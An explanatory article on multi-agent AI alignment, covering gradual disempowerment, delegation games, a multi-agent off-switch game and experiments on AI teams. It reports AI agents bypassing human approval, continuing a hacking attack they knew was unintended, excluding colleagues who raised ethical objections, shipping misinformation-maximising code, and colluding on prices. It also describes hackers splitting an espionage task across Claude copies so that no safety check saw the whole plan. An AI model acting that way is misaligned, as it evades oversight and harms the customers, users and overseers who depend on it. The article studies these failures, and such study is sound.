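# Whether societies of AI agents pose an alignment problem of their own

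## Aligning one AI system and aligning a society

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Most research in the field is about one system at a time, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a future machine more capable than any human. A smaller body of work is about the possibility that many AI systems, each doing what its owner asks, could together leave people with an economy, a state or a culture that no longer serves them. Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate problem. Some think it would remain even if every system behaved as intended. Others think it is really a problem of AI systems with the wrong goals, or of power concentration, in which a small group gains control over most resources and decisions.

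### One system and its principal

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Today's AI agents are mostly language models that can run programs, browse websites and send messages on their own until they finish a task. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Economists also use the term for an owner who hires a manager. Single-AI alignment means making one AI system, taken by itself, act as its principal intends.

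People cannot give a machine their intentions directly, so they give it a proxy, such as an instruction, a score to maximise or a set of rated examples. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the modern concern that the proxy may not match the intention to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 told his readers to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really wanted. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of open customer complaints could close them all unanswered, which would meet the specification but defeat the company's purpose. "What people want" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment. An agent that places a bet for a gambler follows the gambler's instruction but may well damage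 the gambler's interests.

A case from 2026 illustrates the ordinary meaning of misalignment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Großmann, the agents recognised that the attack was outside what people had intended, but continued. One explained its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it". METR classed the episode as misalignment, although the mention of peers suggests that other agents' behaviour already played some part.

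The classic worry is much larger and concerns a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at almost everything, that has acquired the wrong goal. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them, including people. In a less fanciful version, the system behaves well while humans can still correct it, then acts abruptly once they cannot. In both versions, a single system causes the harm, and it would not have done so if it had the right goal.

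### What it means to call an economy aligned

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) defines alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and applies this definition to economies, cultures and states as well as AI systems. A society can be well aligned in this sense without being just, since its economy can supply most of what its members want and still treat some of them badly. The definition doesn't specify how to weigh the wants of people who disagree, so it is of little use for fine comparisons between two societies. It is more useful for identifying large changes, such as one after which most people can no longer afford food or get a hearing from their government.

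Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. A person in a rich country can buy one almost anywhere because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly working for their own gain, keep a long chain of production running. The economy looks helpful to the drinker because she has money to spend, and she has money mainly because other people will pay for her work. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this picture is simplified and leaves out monopolies and the real troubles of the coffee trade.

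Unlike an AI agent, an economy has no principal who gave it a goal, so nobody can correct its specification or retrain it. People influence it explicitly when they act on purpose, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have implicit influence because the economy needs their work and cooperation, whether or not they think about it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could weaken both kinds of influence by making human work dispensable.

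Much of this influence works through feedback loops, in which a system's results act back on the system. A corrective loop reduces deviations. Elections are meant to work this way. If a government lets the hospitals decay, voters notice and remove it, and its successor spends more on hospitals to stay in office. A reinforcing loop enlarges deviations. Großmann takes an example from research by Ensign and colleagues on predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one happens to have a few more reports. The software sends more officers there, they record more crime because they are there to see it, and the software uses the new records to send still more patrols. Ensign and colleagues showed that the loop can keep escalating even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go.

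Großmann treats the policing case as evidence that an acceptable action can set off harmful feedback. One could answer that the software was never aligned, because the police wanted to know where crime happens and got a model distorted by their own patrols. Much of the dispute over societal alignment is similarly about whether a bad result came from the parts acting together or from one part that failed its principal.

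### From Moloch to gradual disempowerment

The best-known early statement of the decentralised view is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg as the force behind the miseries of civilisation. Alexander used the name for what he called multipolar traps, in which many parties compete for something and can gain an edge by giving up some other value. Those who give it up prosper, while the rest lose ground or disappear. Once all the survivors have given it up, nobody has an edge any more, and the value is gone. One of his examples is a garment maker who would like to pay his workers better but cannot, because his prices would rise and cheaper rivals would drive him out of business. The rivals may be in the same position. This is a collective action problem, in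 which each party's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them.

Alexander asked why such traps had not already ruined everything. In part of his answer, he anticipated Kulveit and colleagues by a decade. However hard it competes, a coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and offer working conditions that Ethiopians will accept, so competition serves both groups to some extent. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the plantation no longer has to keep workers content. He argued that technology in general removes such restraints, leaving coordination between competitors as the main defence.

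The blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the essay is too pessimistic because Alexander seems to assume that people are wholly selfish. If they are only 95 per cent selfish, the post argues, niceness can win. This is a fair point about small groups with some slack, but it is weaker against the garment example, where the makers may already be kind and lack only a guarantee that the others will not undercut them.

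Alexander's own remedy was a superintelligence that shares human values and is far enough ahead of every rival to suppress the competition permanently. In his view, aligning a single AI would therefore solve the decentralised problem, at least if one system became dominant.

The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought a similar idea into policy debate in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time divided AI risks into misuse by bad people and accidents with faulty systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and the one agent who took it. They proposed to also examine how a technology changes everyone's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology, which they called a structural perspective. One of their examples is the outbreak of the First World War. On one reading, Europe's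 interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war even though the trains ran as planned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set it off.

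The article's AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The case shows how incentives can contribute to what looks like a technical fault. It fits less well with another of the article's claims, that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. An engineer who left the brake on would have prevented this crash, although the pressure that made further crashes more likely would have remained.

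In an online discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah explained that "structural" meant the fault lay in the structure, and no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The category later entered the safety planning of Google DeepMind, where Dafoe was by then working. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the company means to prevent severe harm from AI. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that could not have been prevented just by changing one person's conduct or one AI system's alignment or safeguards.

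In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch named structural risk as a forerunner of his own concept, the robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to produce the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, equates one version of structural risk with Critch's concept. It also warns that the category has vague boundaries if it simply means risks with especially important structural causes.

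Kulveit and colleagues generalised the decentralised view in January 2025. Alexander had written about competition and Critch about production, but they covered the economy, culture and the state together and argued that failures in one spread to the others. They called the result gradual disempowerment, meaning that humans slowly lose influence over society as AI replaces them, without AI systems coordinating to seize power.

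### Three senses of "distinct"

People who call the societal problem distinct may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

In the logical sense, the problem is distinct if it can remain even when every AI system is aligned. This depends on whether a property of each agent also holds for the group. Some properties carry over, such as the color of the bricks in a wall, but others do not, such as their low weight. Kulveit and colleagues take the logical view when they write that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows the local specification of its goals. In 2026, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, voiced a milder form of this view, suggesting that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to unwanted results on a global scale. The first experiments give this view some support. Shen,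 Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI teams and concluded in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that alignment "does not compose by default". Großmann argues for the logical claim but concedes that none of the studies he reviewed established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

If any harmful outcome counts as proof that some system was misaligned, the logical claim is false by definition and no experiment could support it. Großmann therefore recommends fixing the target before the outcome is known, much as a court judges negligence by what a person could have known at the time. The definition of structural risk that Shah and colleagues use could instead make the claim too easy to support, because it includes harms that aligning any one system would not prevent but aligning all of them might. If a thousand trading programs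 each defraud their clients and together wreck a market, repairing one program would change almost nothing, but repairing all of them might remove the harm. That market would count as a structural risk, but it would not support the logical claim, which requires a bad result even when every system serves its principal. The claim also depends on what serving a principal means. Following a local specification is a weaker condition than doing what the principal intends, and a critic can accept that drift is possible under the weaker condition while denying it under the stronger one.

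The problem is causally distinct if it arises by a different route. In the classic story, an AI system pursues a goal of its own and deceives or overpowers the people who might stop it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that requires no deliberate action by any AI, only people and institutions following their local incentives. This claim is weaker than the logical one. Alexander described a separate route to ruin and still thought that a single aligned superintelligence could close it. The routes can also combine in practice. Shah and colleagues expect many concrete scenarios to mix their areas of risk, and an economy that hands more decisions to machines each year would also give a deceptive system more opportunities to cause harm.

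The problem is distinct in the practical sense if it needs different work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers because these scholars have long studied how wars, segregation and climate change can happen without anyone wanting them. They also asked for norms and institutions that change the behaviour of many parties at once. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites a similar call by Evans and colleagues for a move from individual to "institutional" alignment. Shah and colleagues accept this kind of division of labour and leave structural risks out of their plan, because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer is poorly placed to create. The separation is incomplete, though, because they expect their technical methods to help governments too. A regulator can demand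 that AI systems obey a loosely worded rule only if developers know how to train systems to obey one. Kulveit and colleagues would like a new field, tentatively called "ecosystem alignment", that draws on economics, ecology and the study of institutions. They add that no one yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

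## Why loyal agents can produce results their principals do not want

A single case in which every agent does exactly what its principal wants, yet every principal ends up worse off, shows that alignment can fail to carry over from agents to a group. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers many such cases, most of them older than AI agents. They are easy to construct, but it is harder to say how much they depend on their assumptions and what they have to do with AI in particular.

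### Ten principals and ten loyal agents

In an invented example, ten people each have a perfectly loyal AI agent, which pursues only what its principal wants and makes no mistakes. Each agent can choose whether to take an action that gives its own principal 3 units of benefit but takes 1 unit from each of the ten people, including that principal. The principals might be ten fishing firms on one lake, where an extra boat brings its owner a catch but leaves fewer fish for everyone.

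An agent works out that acting would gain its principal 3 and lose her 1, a net gain of 2. This is true whatever the other nine agents do, so the agent acts. The others reason in the same way. Each principal then gains 3 from her own agent's action but loses 1 from each of the ten actions, which leaves her at 3 − 10 = −7. If no agent had acted, each principal would have been at 0.

This outcome is the example's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can do better for its principal by changing only its own choice. If one agent alone held back, its principal would fall from −7 to −9 and could reasonably complain that her agent was misaligned. She would still bear the losses from the other nine agents' actions but would no longer gain 2 from her own agent's.

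The trouble comes from the loss of 9 that each action imposes on other people, an effect economists call an externality. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) say that an AI system causes an externality when it affects others without their agreement and without compensation. They call single-AI alignment direct alignment, and they call a system socially aligned if it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. All ten agents are directly aligned but not socially aligned.

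Any one of three changes would prevent this result. The first is for the agents to give equal weight to all ten principals. Each action then has a value of 3 − 10 = −7, so no agent takes it and everyone stays at 0.

Now suppose the agents have their old goals back but can sign a binding agreement to hold back. If nine have signed, a loyal agent would rather stay out, because its principal then gets 2 while the others get −1 each. The agreement works if it takes effect only once all ten have signed, because an agent that refuses then leaves every principal, including its own, at −7. A partial agreement can help too. If only four sign, their principals get −6 each, slightly better than −7, although the principals of the six agents that keep acting get −3 each.

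Finally, suppose a charge of 2.5 per action replaces the agreement. Acting is now worth 3 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5 to the principal, so the agents hold back and nobody pays. Any charge above 2 would have this effect, but a charge of 2.5 would not stop an action that did the same damage and gained its principal 5. A charge of 9, equal to the harm to the other nine people, would make each agent's calculation match the group's, however much its principal gained. Economists call this internalising the externality. It would still permit an action that gained its principal 12, because that exceeds the total harm of 10. Korinek and Balwit likewise say that the aim is to take externalities properly into account, which need not mean reducing them to zero.

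Only the first of these repairs changes what the agents want. The agreement and the charge change the situation in which the ten agents choose, but each agent still cares only about its own principal. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) goes further and argues that a well-designed structure can get reliable group behaviour from unreliable agents, so a group can be better aligned than its members as well as worse. Human organisations do not assume that every employee shares their goals, so they separate duties and have people check each other's work. The paper proposes doing the same with AI agents by controlling which information each can see.

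### How large the gap can be

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) studied the general case, in which several principals each hand their decisions to an agent and the agents then interact. They measured the welfare that the principals lose as a share of the range from everyone getting their worst result to everyone getting their best. In the ten-principal example, this range runs from −9 to 2, and the principals lose 7 out of 11, or about 64 per cent. They proved that the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, even with two agents that have two actions each. In their proof, each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always makes the best reply to the other, and the bad outcome is the only equilibrium.

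Sourbut and colleagues also separated four things that affect how well the principals do: how closely each agent shares its principal's preferences, how competently it pursues them, how similar the agents' preferences are to one another, and how well the agents cooperate. Any one of these can vary while the other three stay the same, so tests of a single agent's loyalty cannot show how well a group will cooperate. They also constructed games in which the agents' preferences become almost identical and the loss still approaches its maximum, so similar preferences do not guarantee a good outcome either.

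These proofs show that such results are possible, which is all the logical claim requires, but not how often they occur. Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each and found that the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in such small games. Random games are a poor guide to markets or governments, though, where people have often made rules to prevent the worst outcomes.

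*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden capability alone, can reach it together if it requires two ingredients and each agent has one. The counterexample is deliberately minimal and few people would have doubted it, but it matters because developers often test components separately and then connect them. Will Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a real case in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). A hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to other copies of Claude, none of which could see the whole plan. The hackers were the principals, so this is a case of misuse and not evidence that loyal agents harm the people they serve. It does show why a safety check on each part can miss what the whole is doing.

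*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing the order in which agents took their turns greatly changed the group's decisions, even though all of them were instructed to follow the same standards. An agent instructed to follow a standard is not necessarily aligned with it, so a critic could blame the agents rather than the order. For Großmann, the practical lesson is that if alignment is supposed to justify releasing a model, it has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems.

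### Two agents and one off switch

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI often want it to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people oversee, correct and switch it off. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the off-switch game to show why an agent might choose to be corrigible. The agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. It wants what is good for the human but is unsure what that is. If the human always decides correctly, waiting does no harm and prevents mistakes. But an agent that is confident enough will prefer to act without asking if the human sometimes decides badly.

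*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) calculates when the agent waits, assuming its beliefs follow a bell curve. Let μ be the benefit the agent expects from acting, σ its uncertainty about that benefit, and β a measure of how error-prone the human is. The agent waits if μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). With σ and β both equal to 1, it waits if it expects a benefit between −0.5 and 0.5. The agent acts if μ is above that range and switches itself off if μ is below it.

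They then put two such agents under one human, a marketing manager, with each agent controlling an advertising campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them 40 to 60. When the other agent is switched off, each agent prefers to wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. When both are active, both launch without asking. If the second agent launches and the first waits, the manager might run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Launching guarantees the first agent's campaign part of the budget, so the agent expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting. The second agent has a similar reason to launch, and both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random.

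Unlike the fishing firms in the earlier example, which had conflicting interests, these two agents both want their firm to do well. They differ only in what they believe about the campaigns, yet the manager still loses control over both.

The result rests on several assumptions. There is a single overseer, and everyone receives the same payoff. The agents' beliefs are fixed, and each agent knows what the other believes. They choose at the same time and cannot communicate. The manager knows the true value of each campaign but sometimes picks the worse option. This last assumption is essential because an agent could never do better by acting than by waiting if the manager always picked the best available option. The margins are also thin, since an agent that prefers waiting by 0.49 to 0.48 was already close to acting on its own.

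Corrigibility carries over to the group if the benefits of the agents' actions add up, however many agents there are. But Agrawal and colleagues found that small departures from addition can undo it. Suppose that running both campaigns brings an extra benefit of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would wait if it were alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. Once the other agent has launched, the first expects 0.55 from joining in, so it stops waiting. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under several other ways of combining the benefits and consider it the normal case in their model. They leave open whether communication or taking turns would make the problem better or worse.

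In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave a simpler example with two nations, each of which has an AI system that watches for cyberattacks. If both systems wait for human approval in a crisis, each nation gets a payoff of 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. The example has two equilibria, one in which both systems wait and one in which both act. Unlike the agents of the fishing firms, a system that expects the other to wait has no reason to act, so a credible assurance could be enough to keep both waiting without any penalty. Agrawal and colleagues still count the pair as collectively incorrigible, because their definition of collective corrigibility requires every equilibrium to be safe.

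### Cooperation that harms outsiders

Making AI agents more cooperative can harm people outside the group that cooperates. Suppose that the ten principals are shops and the action is a price cut. As before, each cut gains the shop that makes it 3, this time in new business, and costs each of the ten shops 1, because margins get thinner. Each cut also saves customers 8. When all ten shops cut their prices, they lose 70 between them and their customers gain 80. If the agents sign a binding agreement not to cut prices, like the one that helped the fishing firms, the shops recover their 70 and the customers lose their 80. Such an agreement is a cartel, and it harms customers even though the agents are loyal and cooperate perfectly.

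Agents that gave equal weight to all ten shops would also stop cutting prices, because they would count the shops' net loss of 7 and ignore the customers' gain of 8. Widening an agent's concern from its principal to a group helps only if the group includes the people who stand to lose. Korinek and Balwit similarly note that a firm that improves its product imposes an externality on its rivals by taking their business, but that most societies accept this as long as the firm obeys the law and consumers benefit.

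Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, cite studies in which AI agents divided up markets, as cartels do, without explicit coordination. They worry that colluding agents may abandon their objectives and undermine what their users intended. That can happen, but an agent that fixes prices for a shop that cares only about profit may be doing what the shop wants. Anderson thinks developers face a difficult balance, because agents trained to work well together may collude when they shouldn't, while agents trained to compete may turn to exploitation and conflict.

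### What "aligned with everyone" would require

One response to the cartel is to align the agents with everyone affected. For the fishing firms, this creates no conflict over whose wishes to follow, since all ten prefer 0 to −7. In other cases, the principals' wishes do conflict. Sourbut and colleagues describe two self-driving cars that can take the motorway, worth 6 to a passenger, or the coast road, worth 2. If both take the motorway, congestion reduces its value to 3 for each passenger. Two loyal cars will both take it anyway. Sending one along the coast would raise the total from 6 to 8, but its passenger would get 2 instead of 3.

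Whether this is an improvement depends on the social welfare function, a rule that scores each outcome by how well it serves everyone. Korinek and Balwit describe a utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's welfare and would split the cars. They also describe a rule named after the philosopher John Rawls, which scores an outcome by the welfare of the worst-off person and would leave both cars on the motorway. An engineer therefore has to choose a rule, because telling the cars to serve both passengers does not determine which route each should take.

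Sometimes people's preferences do not even combine into a consistent ranking. Carichon and colleagues imagine AI agents arranging medical aid after an earthquake. One acts for a charity that wants to deliver aid according to need, others for governments that put their own citizens first, and another for a logistics company that wants to keep costs down. Suppose, as an illustration, that three of these parties rank three delivery plans from best to worst. The charity ranks them A, B, C, one government ranks them B, C, A, and the company ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Whichever plan the agents choose, a majority would prefer another.

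The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a rule for combining people's rankings might have to meet:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
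- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. So a developer cannot give an AI system everyone's rankings and expect it to find a neutral way of combining them.

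The theorem does not rule out agreement in particular cases, and it leaves several ways of making reasonable collective choices. One is majority voting when people's preferences have some structure. In the encyclopedia's example, three bears are choosing the temperature of their porridge. Each has a favourite temperature and likes the porridge less the further it is from that temperature. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, and the middle voter's favourite wins.

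Another way is to give up the fifth condition, as the Borda count does by awarding points for each place in a voter's ranking. This rule is meant to reconcile the principals, but it can give their loyal agents a reason to lie. Suppose there are four candidates, who earn four points for a first place, down to one for a last place. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter falsely puts B last, B drops to 9 and A wins. An agent loyal to that voter alone would do the same. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also regards some of Arrow's demands as too strict and considers relaxing the fifth.

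People can also supply more information than a ranking. They might grade each option as good, acceptable or terrible, and the group could then rank the options by their median grades. This satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, but it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he believed that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). The economist Amartya Sen disagreed. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that he showed more rules become possible if people's welfare can be compared even in limited ways, such as by judging that one person is worse off than another. Adding up the gains and losses of ten fishing firms already involves a comparison of this kind.

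Korinek and Balwit suggest a more modest target. A society may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. An AI system would count as socially aligned if it never went against the agreed part of the ranking. Rights work similarly, by forbidding some choices and leaving others open. The standard seems workable for preventing disasters that nearly everyone wants to avoid, but it gives little guidance on dividing the earthquake aid.

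### An old problem with new participants

A sceptic can fairly object that none of this is specific to AI. If the ten fishing firms had employed loyal human managers, each would also have ended up at −7. On this view, loyal AI agents are just new employees in a collective action problem, a kind of problem people have long dealt with through laws, taxes and treaties.

The objection is logically correct, but AI can change the size of the problem and how well the old remedies work. Korinek and Balwit note that AI systems can already have almost instant effects anywhere in the world. If the ten agents made their choice once a minute instead of once a week, each principal would lose more than 70,000 in a week, perhaps before anyone had met to discuss it.

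The harm also grows with the number of principals. If there were only two and each action still left everyone 1 worse off, both could act and finish 1 ahead. If a hundred acted, each would finish 97 behind. Software is easy to copy, so the number of agents could grow much faster than a workforce could. Anderson argues that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in a situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to follow. A human workforce is more varied, and some employees might refuse to take part in something they thought harmful, whereas a perfectly loyal agent would refuse only if its principal wanted it to.

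Charges and penalties depend on finding out who caused the harm, which may become more difficult. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, give the example of an AI system that moves ventilators between hospital patients against the doctors' protocol. The doctors did not make the decision, and the developer could not have foreseen it. Tibebu and Shemtaga proved that when people and sufficiently independent AI agents influence one another in a loop, no scheme that assigns responsibility to individuals can meet four conditions they consider minimal. One condition is that the shares of responsibility add up to the whole outcome, and another is that nobody is held responsible for more than they could foresee. They acknowledge that their theorem depends on a specific model and is more conditional than Arrow's impossibility theorem. Courts can already deal with part of the problem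 by holding several defendants jointly liable for a harm that cannot be divided between them.

AI might also make agreements easier. People often fail to cooperate because they cannot tell whether others will keep their word. If principals could inspect one another's agents and confirm that they would keep an agreement, the fishing firms might reach 0 without a regulator, though it is disputed whether aligned agents would negotiate their way out of such traps. There would still be an advantage in staying outside an agreement that others keep, and the question of who should give way when interests conflict would remain. The shops could also use such inspections to make sure that no member of their cartel cut its prices.

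## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

A proof that loyal agents can harm their principals doesn't show how real AI systems behave in groups. In recent years researchers have tested groups of language models in simulated firms, markets and debates, and some of these groups behaved worse than the same models do alone. Such a result supports the claim that loyal agents can do harm only if no individual agent was at fault. In several experiments some agents clearly were at fault, and in others it is hard to tell.

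### Teams against single agents

Shen and colleagues made the most direct comparison by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to what they call an AI organisation, a team of agents with different roles that exchange messages and work towards one goal. The team and the single agent ran on the same model, so any difference had to come from the way they worked.

In ten of the 12 tasks, a client asks a consultancy for a business proposal. The consultants email one another, and a communications director writes the proposal. Shen and colleagues modelled each of these tasks on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent within 18 months, and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of minorities who refinance repeatedly and pay late fees. In the other two tasks, a project manager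 divides work among the coders on a software team. One task is to build a news recommender that attracts as many views as possible, in a setting where false stories tend to get more views. The other is to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

Shen and colleagues scored the software by running it. They based the business score on views or cost per patient, and the ethics score on the share of misinformation or missed sepsis cases. They scored the proposals by averaging the ratings of seven AI models on two scales from 1 to 7. The business scale followed the marking scheme of a consulting competition. The ethics scale was based on Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and covered issues such as discrimination, privacy and cruelty.

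With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than the single agents on business and lower on ethics. On the bank task, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. The single agent refused to target poor borrowers and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed to find customers through low-income postcodes, offer them automatic refinancing and keep records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

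Across the ten consultancy tasks, the single agents led by 2.92 points on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of the lead came from refusals, which earned almost full marks for ethics and were more common among single agents. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

AI graders might also reward cautious wording. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team had written them, and to judge what each would do if someone carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, these raters gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38. The AI graders had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, a somewhat larger gap in the same direction. The raters were members of the public, not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so the study can't show how closely two raters would have agreed.

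A low ethics score means a departure from Anthropic's standard, and a team can score low while still doing what the client asked. The bank asked for profit, and the team served that request better than the single agent did. If the client is the principal, the consultancy results mostly show harm to outsiders. The news task is a clearer case of failing the principal, because the instructions set a limit of less than 5 per cent misinformation among the top 50 stories. In one pair of runs, the single agent's program produced 20 per cent and the team's produced 88 per cent. One member of the team had written in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation, but another had written code that ranked the most suspect articles first.

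### Why colleagues did not catch the problem

Shen and colleagues looked for causes in the transcripts. Dividing the work left many agents with a fragment of the problem, and ethical limits tended to disappear when nobody had written them into that fragment. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised concerns, but those who worked on financial projections or web searches usually did not. Some of these specialized agents ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to the objectors, so the objections often failed to reach the final proposal. Other agents were too obliging, and when a colleague suggested something unethical, they added a caveat and passed it on.

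The gap appeared in the software teams even though coders needed a colleague's approval for their work. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. In one run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though its own ranking algorithm was more balanced. Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent may check its own work less carefully because it assumes that ethics is someone else's job. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on reading transcripts. A better test would compare teams with and without a reviewer who sees the whole task and can block the result.

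Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and varied their hierarchies and contact lists. Team structure had little effect on the ethics score, which depended much more on how many agents had prompts telling them to ignore ethics.

A critic could blame much of this on individual agents. An agent that leaves a colleague off its emails for objecting to discrimination is hardly following Anthropic's constitution. The case of the coder whose instructions never mention an ethical limit is more plausibly a group failure, because nothing in its own task may look wrong.

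### How much depends on the model

The ethics gap shrank with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safe behaviour as an agent. On the scale from 0 to 1, it fell from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to less than 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task it stayed at 0.14, although single agents and teams both recommended less misinformation than before. Better training of one model can therefore carry over to teams, but not reliably. Even in the consultancy, the teams produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores on two of the ten tasks.

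The other models provide less evidence. For Claude Sonnet 4, the main text of the paper reports gaps about as large as those for Opus 4.1, but the appendix reports notably lower ethics scores for teams only when the prompts told the agents to ignore ethics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, so its scores had little room to fall in teams. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send correctly formatted emails, which made the teams worse at business too. Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published standard and found differences on only some tasks, the largest being 1.4 points on the bank task.

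Shen and colleagues claim only that, in some realistic settings, a model follows its developer's standard when it works alone but not when it works as part of a team. They do not claim that every model has this problem, and they accept that other kinds of team might behave better than single agents.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Unlike members of a team, sellers in a market are supposed to compete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight Claude agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. In its simplest form, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so a seller that charges 15 loses the whole market to a rival at 14.99, and sellers keep undercutting each other until prices are close to cost.

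When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a channel, they watched the public price list and matched one another's prices to the penny.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines autonomous algorithmic collusion as algorithms reaching prices above the competitive level without anyone having designed them to collude. Economists first found it in simpler learning programs, and Fish and colleagues later found it in language models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this collusion persists when the sellers differ. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, and told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "myopic" ones to consider only the short term.

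| Sellers in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one myopic agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
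| Five patient agents | 3% |

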